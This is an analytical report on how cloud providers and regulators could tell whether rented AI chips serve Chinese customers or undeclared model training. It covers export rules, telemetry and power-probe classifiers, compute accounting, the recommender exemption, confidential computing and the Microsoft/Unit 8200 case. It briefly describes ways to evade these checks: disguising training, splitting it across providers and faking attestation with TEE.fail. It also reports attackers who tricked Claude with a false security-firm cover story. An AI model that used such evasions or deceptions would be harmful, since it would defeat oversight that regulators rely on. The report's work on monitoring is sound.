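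The largest case is Megaspeed, the Singapore company at the centre of the chip-smuggling investigation. Megaspeed bought about $4.6 billion of Nvidia equipment and rented much of it to Alibaba, NextShark reports, citing Bloomberg's review of trade records. Megaspeed almost certainly knew who Alibaba was. In 2024 Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, Apex, lent money to Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, which pledged its entire business as security, according to Daily Sabah's *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at center of Nvidia crisis*. Whether some of Megaspeed's chips also went to China illegally is a separate question. Megaspeed denies that they did, prosecutors have charged nobody at the company, and Alibaba says Apex never diverted restricted chips.

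How much Nvidia knew is harder to judge. Megaspeed began in 2023 as the Singapore unit of the Chinese gaming and cloud company 7Road, and it was soon ordering chips on a huge scale. This history was publicly available, yet Shilov reports in *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* that Nvidia denied in October 2025 that Megaspeed had any ties to China. Daily Sabah cites a Financial Times report that Megaspeed had used its relationship with Alibaba to become an official Nvidia cloud partner, which would make the denial difficult to explain. In November 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, publicly asked whether Nvidia had known its client.

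American officials were slow as well, despite having far greater powers than a data centre operator. The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. The department put Megaspeed and Apex on the Entity List on 23 November 2026. Eastland and Diaz report in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe* that the government had been investigating Megaspeed's ownership for more than a year. A provider has to decide about a customer before that customer goes elsewhere.

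The rentals seemed lawful at the time. BIS had advised that selling computing capacity fell outside the export rules because the provider wasn't shipping anything to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes this advice and calls the position of Chinese companies using data centres in third countries "less settled". BIS now maintains that such rentals have been illegal since October 2023, when it banned exports of advanced chips to third countries "for" a company with its headquarters in China. A provider's records of its Chinese customers may therefore be evidence against it. National Law Review expects BIS's position to surprise many companies.

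In the Indosat and Megaspeed cases, the provider knew who its customer was and appeared to have legal grounds to go ahead. These cases are weak evidence about how KYC would work under the new rule, because Chinese companies had little reason to disguise themselves while renting looked legal, and they have more reason now. Reporters are also more likely to find customers who weren't hiding.

### A duty to find out who owns the customer

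In September 2025, BIS tried to address hidden ownership with what became known as the affiliates rule. Until then the Entity List applied only to the organisations it named, so a listed company could buy through an unlisted subsidiary, although BIS warned that a subsidiary acting as a front would probably break the law. Under the new rule, any foreign company at least half owned by listed organisations counted as listed too. Mondaq's *New US Commerce Department Global License Requirements For Transactions Involving Affiliates* (2025) estimates that this raised the number of restricted companies from a few thousand to tens of thousands. BIS did not publish the names of the added companies, so exporters had to identify them.

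The rule adds together the stakes of different listed companies. In an example from Kharon, which sells compliance data, one listed company owns 35% of a firm and another owns 15%. Together they own 50%, so the firm is restricted. If that firm owns half of another company, the second company is restricted too, even though the listed companies' combined indirect stake in it is only 25%. The rule covers ownership but not control, so a listed company with 49% and every seat on the board would not trigger it automatically, although BIS would treat the connection as a warning sign.

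BIS also said that exporters had an "affirmative duty" to find out who owned the other parties to a deal. An exporter that knew a listed company held a stake, but couldn't determine its size, had to get a licence before going ahead, so it gained no advantage from not knowing. K&L Gates, a law firm, pointed out that the rule could also apply to cloud hosting if the customer gained access to controlled technology (K&L Gates' *White House Announces One-Year Suspension Of BIS Affiliates Rule* (2025)).

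The rule is not in force. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2025) suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025, about six weeks after it took effect, as part of a trade agreement with China. Days before the year ran out, BIS extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. In *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026), Dechert expects the requirements to return after that date unless BIS acts again.

Lawyers disagree about whether any of the Affiliates Rule still applies during its suspension. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) tells exporters that the duty to resolve ownership continues. K&L Gates reads the suspension as covering the whole rule. That reading seems more likely to be right, because the rule introduced the duty. Older obligations remain. In particular, an exporter who knows that goods are going to a listed company's subsidiary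 should still make sure they won't end up with the listed company.

Even if the affiliates rule returns in January, it may not affect the 800 H200s in Malaysia. It applies only if the Singapore company's owners are on one of the American lists, and most Chinese companies aren't. The November 2026 rule covers any customer whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, whether or not the parent is on a list.

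## Can a provider tell AI training from other computing?

A provider can check for itself what kind of work its machines are doing, though it has to take a customer's ownership chart largely on trust. Chips draw power, heat up and exchange data in patterns that depend on the job, and providers already record many of these signals. Workload classification means inferring a job's type from them, and compute accounting means estimating how many operations a job has used. Neither requires the provider to read the customer's code or data.

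### What training looks like from outside

An AI model consists mainly of parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its answers. Training changes them by repeating three steps many thousands of times:

1. Forward pass: the chips run a batch of examples through the model and measure how wrong its output is.
2. Backward pass: they work back through the model to calculate how much each parameter contributed to the error.
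3. Weight update: they adjust the parameters, also known as weights, to make the error slightly smaller.

Inference uses only the forward pass.

These steps show up in a chip's power draw. *LLM-PowerTrace* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) recorded power ten times a second during 1,788 fine-tuning runs, which train an existing model further, and 405 inference runs. The forward pass appeared as a short stretch of high power. The backward pass lasted longer and its power varied more, partly because a typical layer needs one large matrix multiplication in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. The chips also paused at intervals to save a copy of the model, and their power fell almost to its resting level.

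Power use also follows a pattern during inference. The chip processes the user's prompt in a short burst of high power, then generates the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Generating the answer takes longer and draws less power, because the chip spends much of the time waiting for data from memory. When Wang and colleagues sent a steady stream of requests, power rose and fell with each batch but never dropped to idle.

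In a large training run, thousands of chips each process their own share of the examples, and none can start the next step until all of them have finished and combined their results. *A Hierarchical Semi-Markov Load Model for AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that this makes the whole cluster swing between near-peak and near-idle power every few seconds. *EasyRider* (2026) reports that large clusters can shed 80–95% of their load in a fraction of a second. An ordinary cloud data centre runs millions of small, unrelated jobs, so its total power changes over minutes or hours.

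The power swings are big enough for electricity companies to notice. *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026) describes how they appear in the routine readings that grid operators collect, even when one training job runs across several sites on different substations. It describes power spiking while the chips exchange results, whereas *EasyRider* describes it falling. This disagreement matters little for detection, because regular swings are a sign of training either way.

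Training also tends to keep memory full and average power high, because the chips must store the intermediate results of the forward pass until the backward pass has used them, and customers who pay by the hour try to keep every chip busy. But a busy inference server can also fill its memory and reach its power limit. For *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Robi Rahman and Sabiha Tajdari ran 286 non-training set-ups on an H100 chip and compared them with training by how many calculations the chip did for each byte it fetched from memory. About 35% fell within the range for training. A detector therefore has to look at how the readings change over time as well as how high they are.

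### What the provider already records

Heim and colleagues expected a leading-edge training run to stand out in the records that providers already keep, because it would use tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant rate, with distinctive traffic between servers and little traffic to the internet. Billing records alone would narrow the search, since few customers want thousands of chips with very fast links between them for months.

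The detailed readings are harder to get on bare-metal servers, where the customer controls the operating system. Programs normally read a chip's utilisation and memory use through that system, and Rahman and Tajdari assume that a customer trying to hide training does not control it. On a bare-metal server, the provider would probably need the customer to install a reporting program such as Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence to see anything beyond power, temperature and network traffic.

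### Counting the operations

Compute accounting needs less information. In its guidelines for developers under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission (2025) gives this formula:

operations = number of chips × time in seconds × peak speed of each chip × utilisation

Utilisation here means the share of its peak speed that a chip actually achieves. Suppose a customer rents 758 H200s, just enough to cross the November 2026 rule's threshold of 12 million TPP. Each can do about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and a day has 86,400 seconds. At 40% utilisation, the cluster performs

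758 × 86,400 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 ≈ 2.6 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations a day.

It would take about 382 days, a little over a year, to reach the AI Act's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>.

The provider knows the number of chips and the time almost exactly, but the 40% is a guess. Heim and colleagues used 34% in an example, which would lengthen the 382 days to about 449, while the Commission's worked examples assume 50%, which would shorten them to 305. The chip's "GPU utilisation" reading doesn't provide the true percentage, because it reports how much of the time the chip was doing anything. It can be 100% while the chip works at well under half its peak speed.

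Power draw is an imperfect substitute for a count of a chip's operations. Wang and colleagues found that larger jobs drew more power only until the chip reached its power limit, after which they took longer instead. A power reading at the limit is therefore a poor guide to how many operations the chip is doing each second.

The provider can set an upper limit on the customer's computation without guessing. Even at 100% utilisation, which no real job achieves, the 758 chips would need about 153 days to reach 10<sup>25</sup> operations, whatever the customer was running, unless it used an 8-bit number format. An H200 works about twice as fast in that format, and the Commission counts every operation equally, regardless of precision. To be certain, the provider would have to start asking questions after about 76 days.

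Another source of error is that the law's count of training compute differs slightly from the training a provider would see. The Commission wants developers to include the computing that produced private synthetic data, meaning text or images generated by one model to train another. A provider would see that work as inference. Developers may leave out exploratory experiments that only taught their staff something, although much of that work would look like training. The Commission accepts estimates that are within 30% in the developer's best judgement, so a developer could honestly report 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> when the true figure was 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup>, which is above the legal threshold.

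Developers can also work out the total from the model. For many large language models, the total is roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens, because each parameter needs about two operations per token in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. The Commission's example is a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, which gives 7.5 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations. The 758 H200s could do that in just under three days. A provider can't use this method because it doesn't know the number of parameters or training tokens, but a regulator could compare the developer's figure with the provider's. If a developer declared only that model and had rented the chips for three months, about thirty times as much computing would need another explanation.

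Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, apply the same idea to whole data centres. The operator would keep a register of what its chips had done, inspectors would check the entries, and the operator would then show that the unexplained chip-hours were too few for a forbidden training run. The operator of a big site would have to explain nearly all of its chip-hours. At 40% utilisation, a training run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations takes about 7 million H200-hours. A data centre with 100,000 H200s has 876 million chip-hours a year, so if the operator explained 99% of them, the remaining 1% would still be enough for that run.

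Each provider can also count only its own chips. If a customer rented 758 H200s from each of three providers and used them all for the same model, it would reach 10<sup>25</sup> operations after about 127 days, but each provider's records would show only a third of that. Heim and colleagues suggest recording the rate of computing as well as the total, since a high rate would stand out before any one provider's total did. The American order of 2023, now revoked, had such a threshold for clusters capable of more than 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second, according to Ansari. That is about 100,000 H200s, so the threshold would not have covered any of the three clusters in this example.

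Providers would have to compare records to add up the parts of a training job split between them, as Egan and Heim suggested. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) says such jobs would probably be difficult to detect otherwise. It also warns that newer training methods make splitting a job more practical, though it is unsure how likely anyone is to try. Providers would also have to recognise which of their own jobs were training, not just share records of chip-hours, because a customer might use one provider for training and another to serve a finished model to the public.

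### The June 2026 experiment

Until recently, there was little evidence that providers could tell AI training from other computing. The usual reference was the MIT Supercloud dataset, a collection of readings from more than 3,000 AI jobs at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Classifiers built on it reached 95% accuracy at telling ten types of AI model apart, which is a different problem from separating training and inference. Heim and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that researchers had mostly run the jobs in such studies themselves, on a few kinds of hardware, and that commercial clouds would be more varied. As late as April 2026, Ansari noted that no published study had measured how often power-based detection of training raised false alarms.

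Rahman and Tajdari published error rates for a broader set of readings two months later. They ran 1,404 jobs on nine models of Nvidia chip, from a laptop chip to the B200 used in large data centres. Of these, 867 were training and 352 were inference. The other 185 included scientific simulations, video rendering, cryptocurrency mining and idle chips. Once a second they collected nine readings that Nvidia chips provide as standard:

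- how busy the processor and the memory were, and how much memory was in use;
- power draw and temperature;
- the clock speeds of the processor and the memory;
- the amount of data entering and leaving the chip.

Collecting these did not measurably slow the jobs. Another method, which reads a chip's detailed performance counters, adds 1,200–5,300% to the running time, which would be impractical for a commercial service.

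The classifier is a random forest, a program that combines the votes of several hundred simple decision trees. In the version intended for real use, one stage decides whether a job is AI, and another decides whether an AI job is training. The training stage uses only how power and memory readings vary over time, not their absolute levels, so that it doesn't memorise the typical wattage of a particular chip.

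The classifier correctly labeled 98.2% of 30-second stretches of readings. It caught 98.9% of the training stretches and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others as training. These rates apply to individual stretches, not whole jobs. Five-second stretches gave almost the same accuracy, so a provider wouldn't have to wait long for an answer.

Accuracy on unfamiliar hardware depended on how varied the training examples were. Classifiers trained on only one chip model often did badly on others, and were frequently wrong more than half the time when trained on a consumer chip and tested on a data centre chip. When Rahman and Tajdari trained a classifier on eight chip models and tested it on the ninth, accuracy was at least 99.4%. This is reassuring for a provider about to install a new generation of Nvidia chips. But the tests covered no other manufacturer, and Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei make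 AI chips that work differently.

### A probe on the power cable

Rahman and Tajdari's results hold only if nobody has tampered with the readings, which an inspector who distrusts the provider can't assume. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* proposes inferring how active a chip is from its timing and memory behaviour, without relying on the manufacturer's counters. Another approach is to measure the chip from outside.

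Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cable of a single H200. The probe senses the magnetic field that the current creates, so it doesn't depend on the operator's software. They recorded 930 traces of five seconds each, at ten million readings a second. The traces covered training and inference with 17 openly available language models, plus 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier sorted the traces into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for language models it had not seen.

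The weight update was the most recognisable part of training. During the update, the chip mostly moves numbers in and out of memory, so its calculating parts are less active and the current dips. Gargiulo and Kulp made sure that every training trace contained at least one complete update. An inspector who recorded five seconds of a very large model's training might miss the update, because one training step can take longer than that.

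A probe like this could threaten customers' privacy in a way that slow telemetry mostly doesn't. Other researchers have used physical signals from chips to work out a model's structure, its weights and text that users had typed. Gargiulo and Kulp found that keeping only one reading in 256 barely affected their detector, so an inspector could probably use a much slower probe and learn less about the customer. The slower probe would still take about 39,000 readings a second, far more than a building's power meter.

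Both classifiers caught less of the training that somebody had deliberately disguised, and in the worst case the share fell below half.

### Why most alarms could be false

The share of a classifier's flags that are correct depends on how common training is. Suppose a provider runs 10,000 jobs and 100 of them are training. A classifier with the June experiment's error rates would flag about 99 of the training jobs and 3.06% of the other 9,900, which is about 303 jobs. Roughly one in four of the 402 flags would be correct.

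Rahman and Tajdari report a much better figure, with 97.4% of flags correct. The classifier is the same, but more than half of their data came from training, so there was much less other work to mistake for training.

The result is very different if the provider checks only jobs that use at least 500 chips for a week. Suppose 150 jobs are that big and 90 of them are training. The classifier then flags 89 of the training jobs and about two others. The threshold excludes the ten small training jobs, but a regulator worried about powerful models wouldn't need reports of those.

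A second check also helps, as long as it doesn't repeat the first one's mistakes. The table assumes that the second check has the same error rates as the first.

| Approach | Training jobs flagged | Other jobs flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check all 10,000 jobs once | 99 | 303 | 25% |
| Check only the 150 largest jobs | 89 | 2 | 98% |
| Check all jobs, then recheck the flagged ones with an unrelated method | 98 | 9 | 91% |
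| The same, but half of the false alarms happen again every time | 98 | 156 | 39% |

Running the same classifier again would probably give something like the last row, because an inference job that uses the chip the way training does will look like training the next time too. A different kind of evidence, such as network traffic, the customer's contract or a phone call, is better.

The example treats the 3.06% as a rate per job, although Rahman and Tajdari measured it on 30-second stretches. A one-hour job contains 120 of these. If errors were random and a single flagged stretch raised an alarm, about 98% of one-hour jobs that weren't training would trigger one. If the provider required most stretches to look like training, random errors would almost never cause a false alarm. Real errors probably cluster in certain kinds of job, so the true rate per job is unknown.

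Heim and colleagues recommend asking customers what they are running and using the classifier to check their answers. This is sensible, since a provider has no reason to investigate training that the customer has already declared. But it makes the base-rate problem worse among the remaining flags. If 95 of the 99 flagged training customers had declared their work, the provider would have 307 unexplained flags, of which four were undeclared training. Staff would investigate about 75 innocent customers for each one with undeclared training. With a size threshold, they would have two innocent customers to call.

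The acceptable error rate also depends on what happens after a flag. Heim and colleagues thought that even a 5% error rate might be too high if it meant reporting innocent customers to a regulator. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier gives a probability, so its user can choose the threshold for a flag. They expect a regulator looking for covert training to accept more false alarms than a provider, which doesn't want to upset paying customers.

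### The precedent of cryptocurrency mining

Cloud companies already look for one kind of unwanted job, cryptocurrency mining, which earns digital coins by doing enormous numbers of calculations. Criminals who break into a cloud account often use it for mining, and the account's owner gets the bill. Google sells a service that scans the memory of customers' virtual machines for traces of mining programs. Amazon has one that raises an alert when a machine contacts internet addresses associated with cryptocurrency. Google has been confident enough in its detection to offer eligible customers up to $1 million towards the cost of mining attacks that it misses.

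This shows that providers can monitor many customers' jobs at once and act on what they find. It is weaker evidence that they can recognise training. Miners tend to use well-known programs and usually have to contact a mining pool, a group that shares the work and the proceeds, whereas a training job doesn't need to contact anyone in particular. The customer is also normally the victim of mining and has chosen to switch the monitoring on. Google's service reads memory, which a customer training a valuable model would be much less likely to allow.

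Academic work on mining is closer to the 2026 experiments. Rahman and Tajdari cite a 2019 paper that showed how to recognise covert mining from a processor's performance counters, and Gargiulo and Kulp cite a 2023 system that recognised it from the magnetic field around a chip.

### What nobody has tested yet

In both 2026 experiments, the researchers chose the jobs and knew what each one was, and neither experiment ran on a live commercial cloud with real customers. Rahman and Tajdari say they left out some common kinds of work, including inference for many users at once, data processing and predictive analytics. Inference for many users is probably the most important omission, because its load rises and falls with demand and it makes up much of the work that a provider would have to avoid flagging by mistake. The November 2026 rule also exempts "commercial recommender systems", the programs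 that choose products or posts to show people, and neither experiment had a category for them.

The tests also used far fewer chips than large training runs do. Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight, in a single server, and Gargiulo and Kulp used one. Large runs are probably easier to recognise, since thousands of chips have to exchange results at every step and their power use rises and falls together. Rahman and Tajdari found training on several chips harder to hide than training on one. But nobody has published error rates for thousands of chips spread over hundreds of servers, where faults, restarts and neighbouring jobs would disturb the pattern.

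Mixed workloads are also hard to classify. A customer may train one model on half of its cluster while serving another to the public from the rest, and may change the split from hour to hour. A single project can also mix training and inference. Developers now often improve a model by having it attempt many problems, scoring the attempts and training it on the results. Producing the attempts is inference, and it can take up much of the computing. Even if a classifier labelled every 30-second stretch correctly, the provider would still have to decide whether to count the time spent producing attempts as training.

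## Can a provider tell what the computing is for?

Suppose a classifier correctly labels every job on a provider's machines, and three customers are training image-recognition models. A hospital wants to find tumours in scans, a retailer wants to sort photographs of returned clothes, and an army wants to spot vehicles in drone footage. All three might start from the same free model and use the same training software. Their chips would then go through the same steps, and the number of calculations in each step would depend on the size of the model and the images, not on what the images show.

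The readings might still differ a little, because hospital scans may be larger than photographs of clothes. But a provider that noticed this would learn only that one customer had larger images.

The purpose can also change after the job has finished. A hospital could train a model to translate for its patients, then sell it to someone who uses it to translate intercepted phone calls. The provider's readings from the training job would be the same whether or not this happened.

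Some details of a workload, such as which data went into a model or whether the developer ran a particular safety test, are more specific than its type but still reveal little about its purpose. Heim and colleagues concluded in 2024 that providers could not check these details without seeing the customer's code or data. They also concluded that a provider could not pick out one dangerous model and shut it down while leaving the customer's other work running.

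The American executive order of 2023, now revoked, required developers to report models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or more than 10<sup>23</sup> if the training data was mainly biological sequences such as DNA. At 40% utilisation, 758 H200s would pass the lower threshold in under four days and the higher one after more than ten years. Whether a customer of that size had to report therefore depended almost entirely on whether it was training mainly on biological sequences, which a provider could not tell by counting operations.

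### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft had to investigate a customer's purpose in 2025, after news organisations reported that the Israeli military was using Azure, the company's cloud service, in the war in Gaza. Microsoft (2025) published the results of a first review on 15 May. The company and an outside firm had interviewed dozens of employees and read documents, and found no evidence that anyone had used Microsoft's technology to harm people in Gaza or that Israel's defence ministry had broken the terms of service.

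According to the statement, Microsoft could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers, or the ministry's work with other cloud companies. Neither happens on Azure, so a reader could easily have assumed that Microsoft knew what the ministry was doing on Azure.

On 6 August, +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* reported that Unit 8200, roughly Israel's equivalent of the NSA, was keeping recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The article was a joint investigation with the Guardian and the Hebrew news site Local Call, based on leaked Microsoft documents and 11 sources in Microsoft and Israeli intelligence. Three intelligence sources said the unit had used the recordings to plan air strikes in Gaza, and several said the project had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks.

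The leaked documents suggested that Microsoft was holding 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data in the Netherlands in July 2025, though the reporters could not tell how much of it belonged to Unit 8200. Microsoft's meters would record the same number of terabytes whether the data was about 200 million hours of audio (the Guardian's conversion), about 4 million hours of high-definition video at 3 gigabytes an hour, or a very large set of backups.

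Microsoft's staff may have learned more by talking to the customer. One intelligence source said that executives at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary were not supposed to know exactly what the data was, but knew that the unit had run out of storage space and that the files were audio. "You don't have to be a genius to figure it out," the source said. Microsoft replied that it had never known of any surveillance of civilians on its services, and that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity.

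Nine days after the article, Microsoft announced another review, led by the law firm Covington & Burling. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, gave employees the first results on 25 September in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025). He said the company had found evidence supporting "elements of" the Guardian's reporting, including the ministry's use of AI services and of Azure storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft had therefore disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions, including specific storage and AI services.

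Smith said nobody had opened the ministry's files. Microsoft bars customers from using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians, but it also promises not to look at customers' content in this kind of investigation. The reviewers therefore worked from Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages.

An Associated Press report carried by SecurityWeek said the review "had determined" that Microsoft's products were helping to carry out mass surveillance, but Smith's statement was more cautious. Microsoft could confirm from financial records how much storage the ministry used and where, and could learn from emails what its staff had heard about it. But to confirm that the files were recordings of phone calls, it would have needed to see them or hear from people who had worked with them. Smith acknowledged that the Guardian's sources had information Microsoft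 could not get because of its privacy commitments. The Israeli military denied that Microsoft had worked with it on storing or processing data, which is hard to reconcile with the storage Microsoft found in its own records.

The May review had also examined documents and found nothing wrong. By August the reviewers had specific allegations to check, and Microsoft said at the time that the Guardian's report was more precise than earlier ones. A customer whose employees don't talk to journalists would be much harder to catch this way.

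Microsoft could act without first proving what the files were. According to its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, the company gave the ministry a chance to show that its use of the disabled services complied with the terms. A provider that can't establish a customer's purpose can still ask the customer to explain it, and stop the service if the explanation is inadequate. But the customer can move to another provider. Intelligence sources told the Guardian that Unit 8200 planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud, according to extracts published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Amazon did not respond to the Guardian's request for comment.

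Microsoft closed the inquiry in June 2026 without changing its findings. It promised closer checks before national security contracts, regular reviews of how its policies apply as circumstances change, more guidance for staff and an anonymous way for them to report concerns. It also promised to look again at how it manages employees with security clearances from foreign governments, who may know what a customer is doing but be forbidden by law to tell their colleagues. All of these measures rely on people rather than on reading more telemetry.

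Microsoft does not say in its summary how much its Israeli staff knew. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026) cites a report in the Israeli newspaper Globes that Microsoft had investigated whether its Israeli subsidiary was open enough with headquarters about the ministry's use of Microsoft's systems. The head of the subsidiary left in May 2026. If staff in Israel knew, the company already had the information its reviewers were trying to reconstruct from invoices.

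### The exemption for recommender systems

Under the US rule of November 2026, a provider's legal position depends on what the computing is for, because the limits on serving Chinese companies do not apply to computing supplied only for "commercial recommender systems". WilmerHale quotes the definition, which covers only tools "exclusively designed and exclusively used" for recommending things to people, including by ranking or filtering what a business offers. The exporter must also report the arrangement to BIS.

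Suppose a Chinese shopping company rents 2,000 H200s in Malaysia to run the recommendations in its app. The provider can partly verify this by checking whether the app exists, whether the chips exchange data with the app's servers, and whether that traffic rises when shoppers are awake. Each exchange should also be very short, whereas a chatbot can take many seconds to write one reply. *RecoGEM* (Qiu, 2026) describes a system that handles more than 1,000 requests a second on each running copy and answers 99% of them within 35 milliseconds.

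The provider can also ask whether the company needs so many chips. If the app has 100 million daily users and each triggers 50 requests a day, that is about 58,000 requests a second on average, and perhaps 175,000 at peak times. If each instance used eight chips and handled 1,000 requests a second, the company would need about 175 instances, or 1,400 chips. Less efficient software could need nearly three times as many, judging by Qiu's comparison with other systems. A request for 2,000 chips is therefore believable, but one for 20,000 would need a good explanation.

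The provider would have to take the word "exclusively" mostly on trust. "Exclusively designed" depends on what the developers intended, and "exclusively used" covers every chip for every hour of the rental. If the company used 5% of its chip time for something else, perhaps at night when fewer people shop, that would be about 876,000 H200-hours a year. At 40% utilisation, this comes to about 1.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, enough to train the European Commission's example model, with 3.8 billion parameters, about 17 times. Evidence of training would not reveal the other work, because recommenders need training too, often repeatedly on new data about what people have clicked.

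Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) describes recommender systems as "used primarily" to filter and suggest. This fairly describes many real systems, but a provider that relied on it could allow a cluster that breaks the rule.

Newer recommenders also work much like language models. Older systems gave each candidate item a score and showed the highest-scoring ones. In generative recommendation, the model writes an item's identifier one token at a time, as a chatbot writes a sentence. The technique is already in large-scale use: Qiu's system has been running for over nine months in applications with hundreds of millions of users.

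It is unclear whether the exemption covers generative recommenders. According to WilmerHale, the definition excludes systems designed or used to generate new content. A generative recommender normally produces only identifiers of existing items, and *ZeroGR* (Qiu, 2026) describes a filter that discards any sequence that doesn't match an item in the catalogue. Under WilmerHale's reading, such a system should qualify. But Legal 500's article on the rule says the exemption does not extend to systems that incorporate generative models, which would exclude it. WilmerHale's reading is closer to the purpose of the definition because it depends on what the system produces and not on how it works, though a cautious provider would still ask BIS.

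The distinction is even harder to apply when a company uses a general language model to rank products. *Decision-Oriented Recommendation Reranking* (Xia, 2026) compares several ways of doing this, including versions based on Qwen, Alibaba's language models. A general model that ranks products could also write software on the same chips, with the same serving program and nearly the same code. Such a model would probably fail the "exclusively designed" test anyway, but a provider that rents out bare-metal servers would not know which model the customer had installed.

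A ranking program can also be used on things that aren't for sale. According to an intelligence officer cited by The Decoder, the Israeli military's Lavender system scored people from 0 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants. The American definition would not cover such a system, because it only suggests people, not anything commercial. But a chip processes lists of people and lists of products alike as rows of numbers, so the provider would have to learn from the customer what a list contained.

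### Companies that can read the requests

A company that serves its own model to customers has better evidence of what the computing is for, because the requests and answers pass through its software. If a customer sends thousands of phone recordings to translate, the company can find out what the callers are saying, though its privacy policy may limit when it looks.

Even the text of a request doesn't always reveal its purpose. A court interpreter and an intelligence officer might both ask for a translation of the same call. Customers can also lie. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used its Claude models to attack about 30 organisations. The hackers had told the model that they worked for a legitimate security company, and had divided the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Anthropic discovered the campaign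 and banned the accounts, but the attackers had already broken into a few of their targets. A company renting out bare-metal servers would have had little chance of discovering the campaign from its own records.

Customers who don't want anyone to read their requests can download an open model and run it on rented chips. So strict monitoring by model companies may push some of the worst users towards the providers that see the least of what their customers do.

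Microsoft was selling the Israeli ministry both kinds of service. It ran the AI services itself, so it may have been able to see some of what passed through them, but it said it had not looked at any of the ministry's content. A company's promises can keep it from learning a customer's purpose even when its technology would allow it to.

### Proving one fact and hiding the rest

Confidential computing makes it harder for a provider to look inside a workload, but it could help a customer show that a particular claim is true. It relies on a protected area of the chip called a trusted execution environment, which Nvidia's H100 and many newer processors have. Data is encrypted outside this area, so even a provider that controls the hypervisor can't read it. The provider can still count the chips and measure their power use.

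The same hardware can prove to an outsider which program is running:

1. The customer publishes its program, or lets an inspector whom both sides trust review it.
2. When the program loads, the hardware calculates a fingerprint of it, a short number that changes if anyone alters even one character.
3. The verifier, which could be the provider or a regulator, sends a random number, and the chip signs it as in a location check, but together with the fingerprint.
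4. The verifier checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the reviewed program.

The verifier then knows that a genuine chip is running the reviewed program, without seeing any of the customer's data. If the program also reports a result, such as a test score, the verifier can trust that too.

Apple already uses this idea to reassure its customers. Since 2024, iPhones have sent some AI requests to Apple's servers only if the servers can prove they are running software that Apple has published for inspection.

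The shopping company in Malaysia could similarly run a recommender that can output only items from a fixed catalogue, let an inspector review the program, and have all 2,000 chips prove regularly that they are running only that program. The catalogue would not be very secret, since shoppers can see it in the app. The review and proofs would be much better evidence for the exemption than a signed statement, but they would take a lot of work. The company would need a new review whenever it changed the program, and it would have to explain every gap in the proofs.

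Proofs about AI training are less developed. Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024 that several organisations were building tools for them, but that nobody had fully validated the techniques in commercial use. One published method for checking training data required the developer to show sensitive data to the verifier, which defeats much of the purpose. Some limits would remain even if the tools worked perfectly:

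| Customer's claim | What a proof could establish | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| The model passed a safety test | This model got this score on this test | Whether the customer changed the model afterwards |
| The training data did not include a certain dataset | None of the files was an exact copy | Edited or converted copies, which have different fingerprints |
| Training used fewer than 10<sup>25</sup> operations | The total for the chips that took part | Training on other chips |
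| Only hospitals will use the model | Very little | The customer's plans, and those of anybody who gets a copy |

The protected mode is also poorly suited to training across many servers on the chips in the Malaysian examples. On the H200 and other chips of its generation, it encrypts data whenever the data moves between the chip and the rest of the server. This slows down jobs that exchange a lot of data, as large training runs do. Nvidia designed the newer Blackwell chips to reduce this slowdown.

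Attackers can also defeat the hardware. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published an attack called TEE.fail. They connected a device costing less than $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory, extracted secret keys, and used them to fake proofs, including proofs that jobs on Nvidia chips were running in the protected mode when they were not.

The attack requires physical access to the server. A customer who rents chips remotely would not normally have that, so an honest provider can still place some trust in its customers' proofs. The data centre's operator does have access, so a regulator who suspects that the operator and the customer are working together would need to inspect the machines as well as the signatures.

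## What do US export rules now require providers to know?

Until recently, US export rules required cloud companies to know very little about their foreign customers. In October 2008, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) received a letter asking how the rules applied to companies that let customers store data and run programs on remote computers. Export law covers goods, software and technical information, and a customer in Jakarta who runs a calculation on a server in Virginia does not receive the server. BIS (2009) therefore advised the following January that selling computing capacity was not in itself an export. This meant a provider did not have to ask where its users came from.

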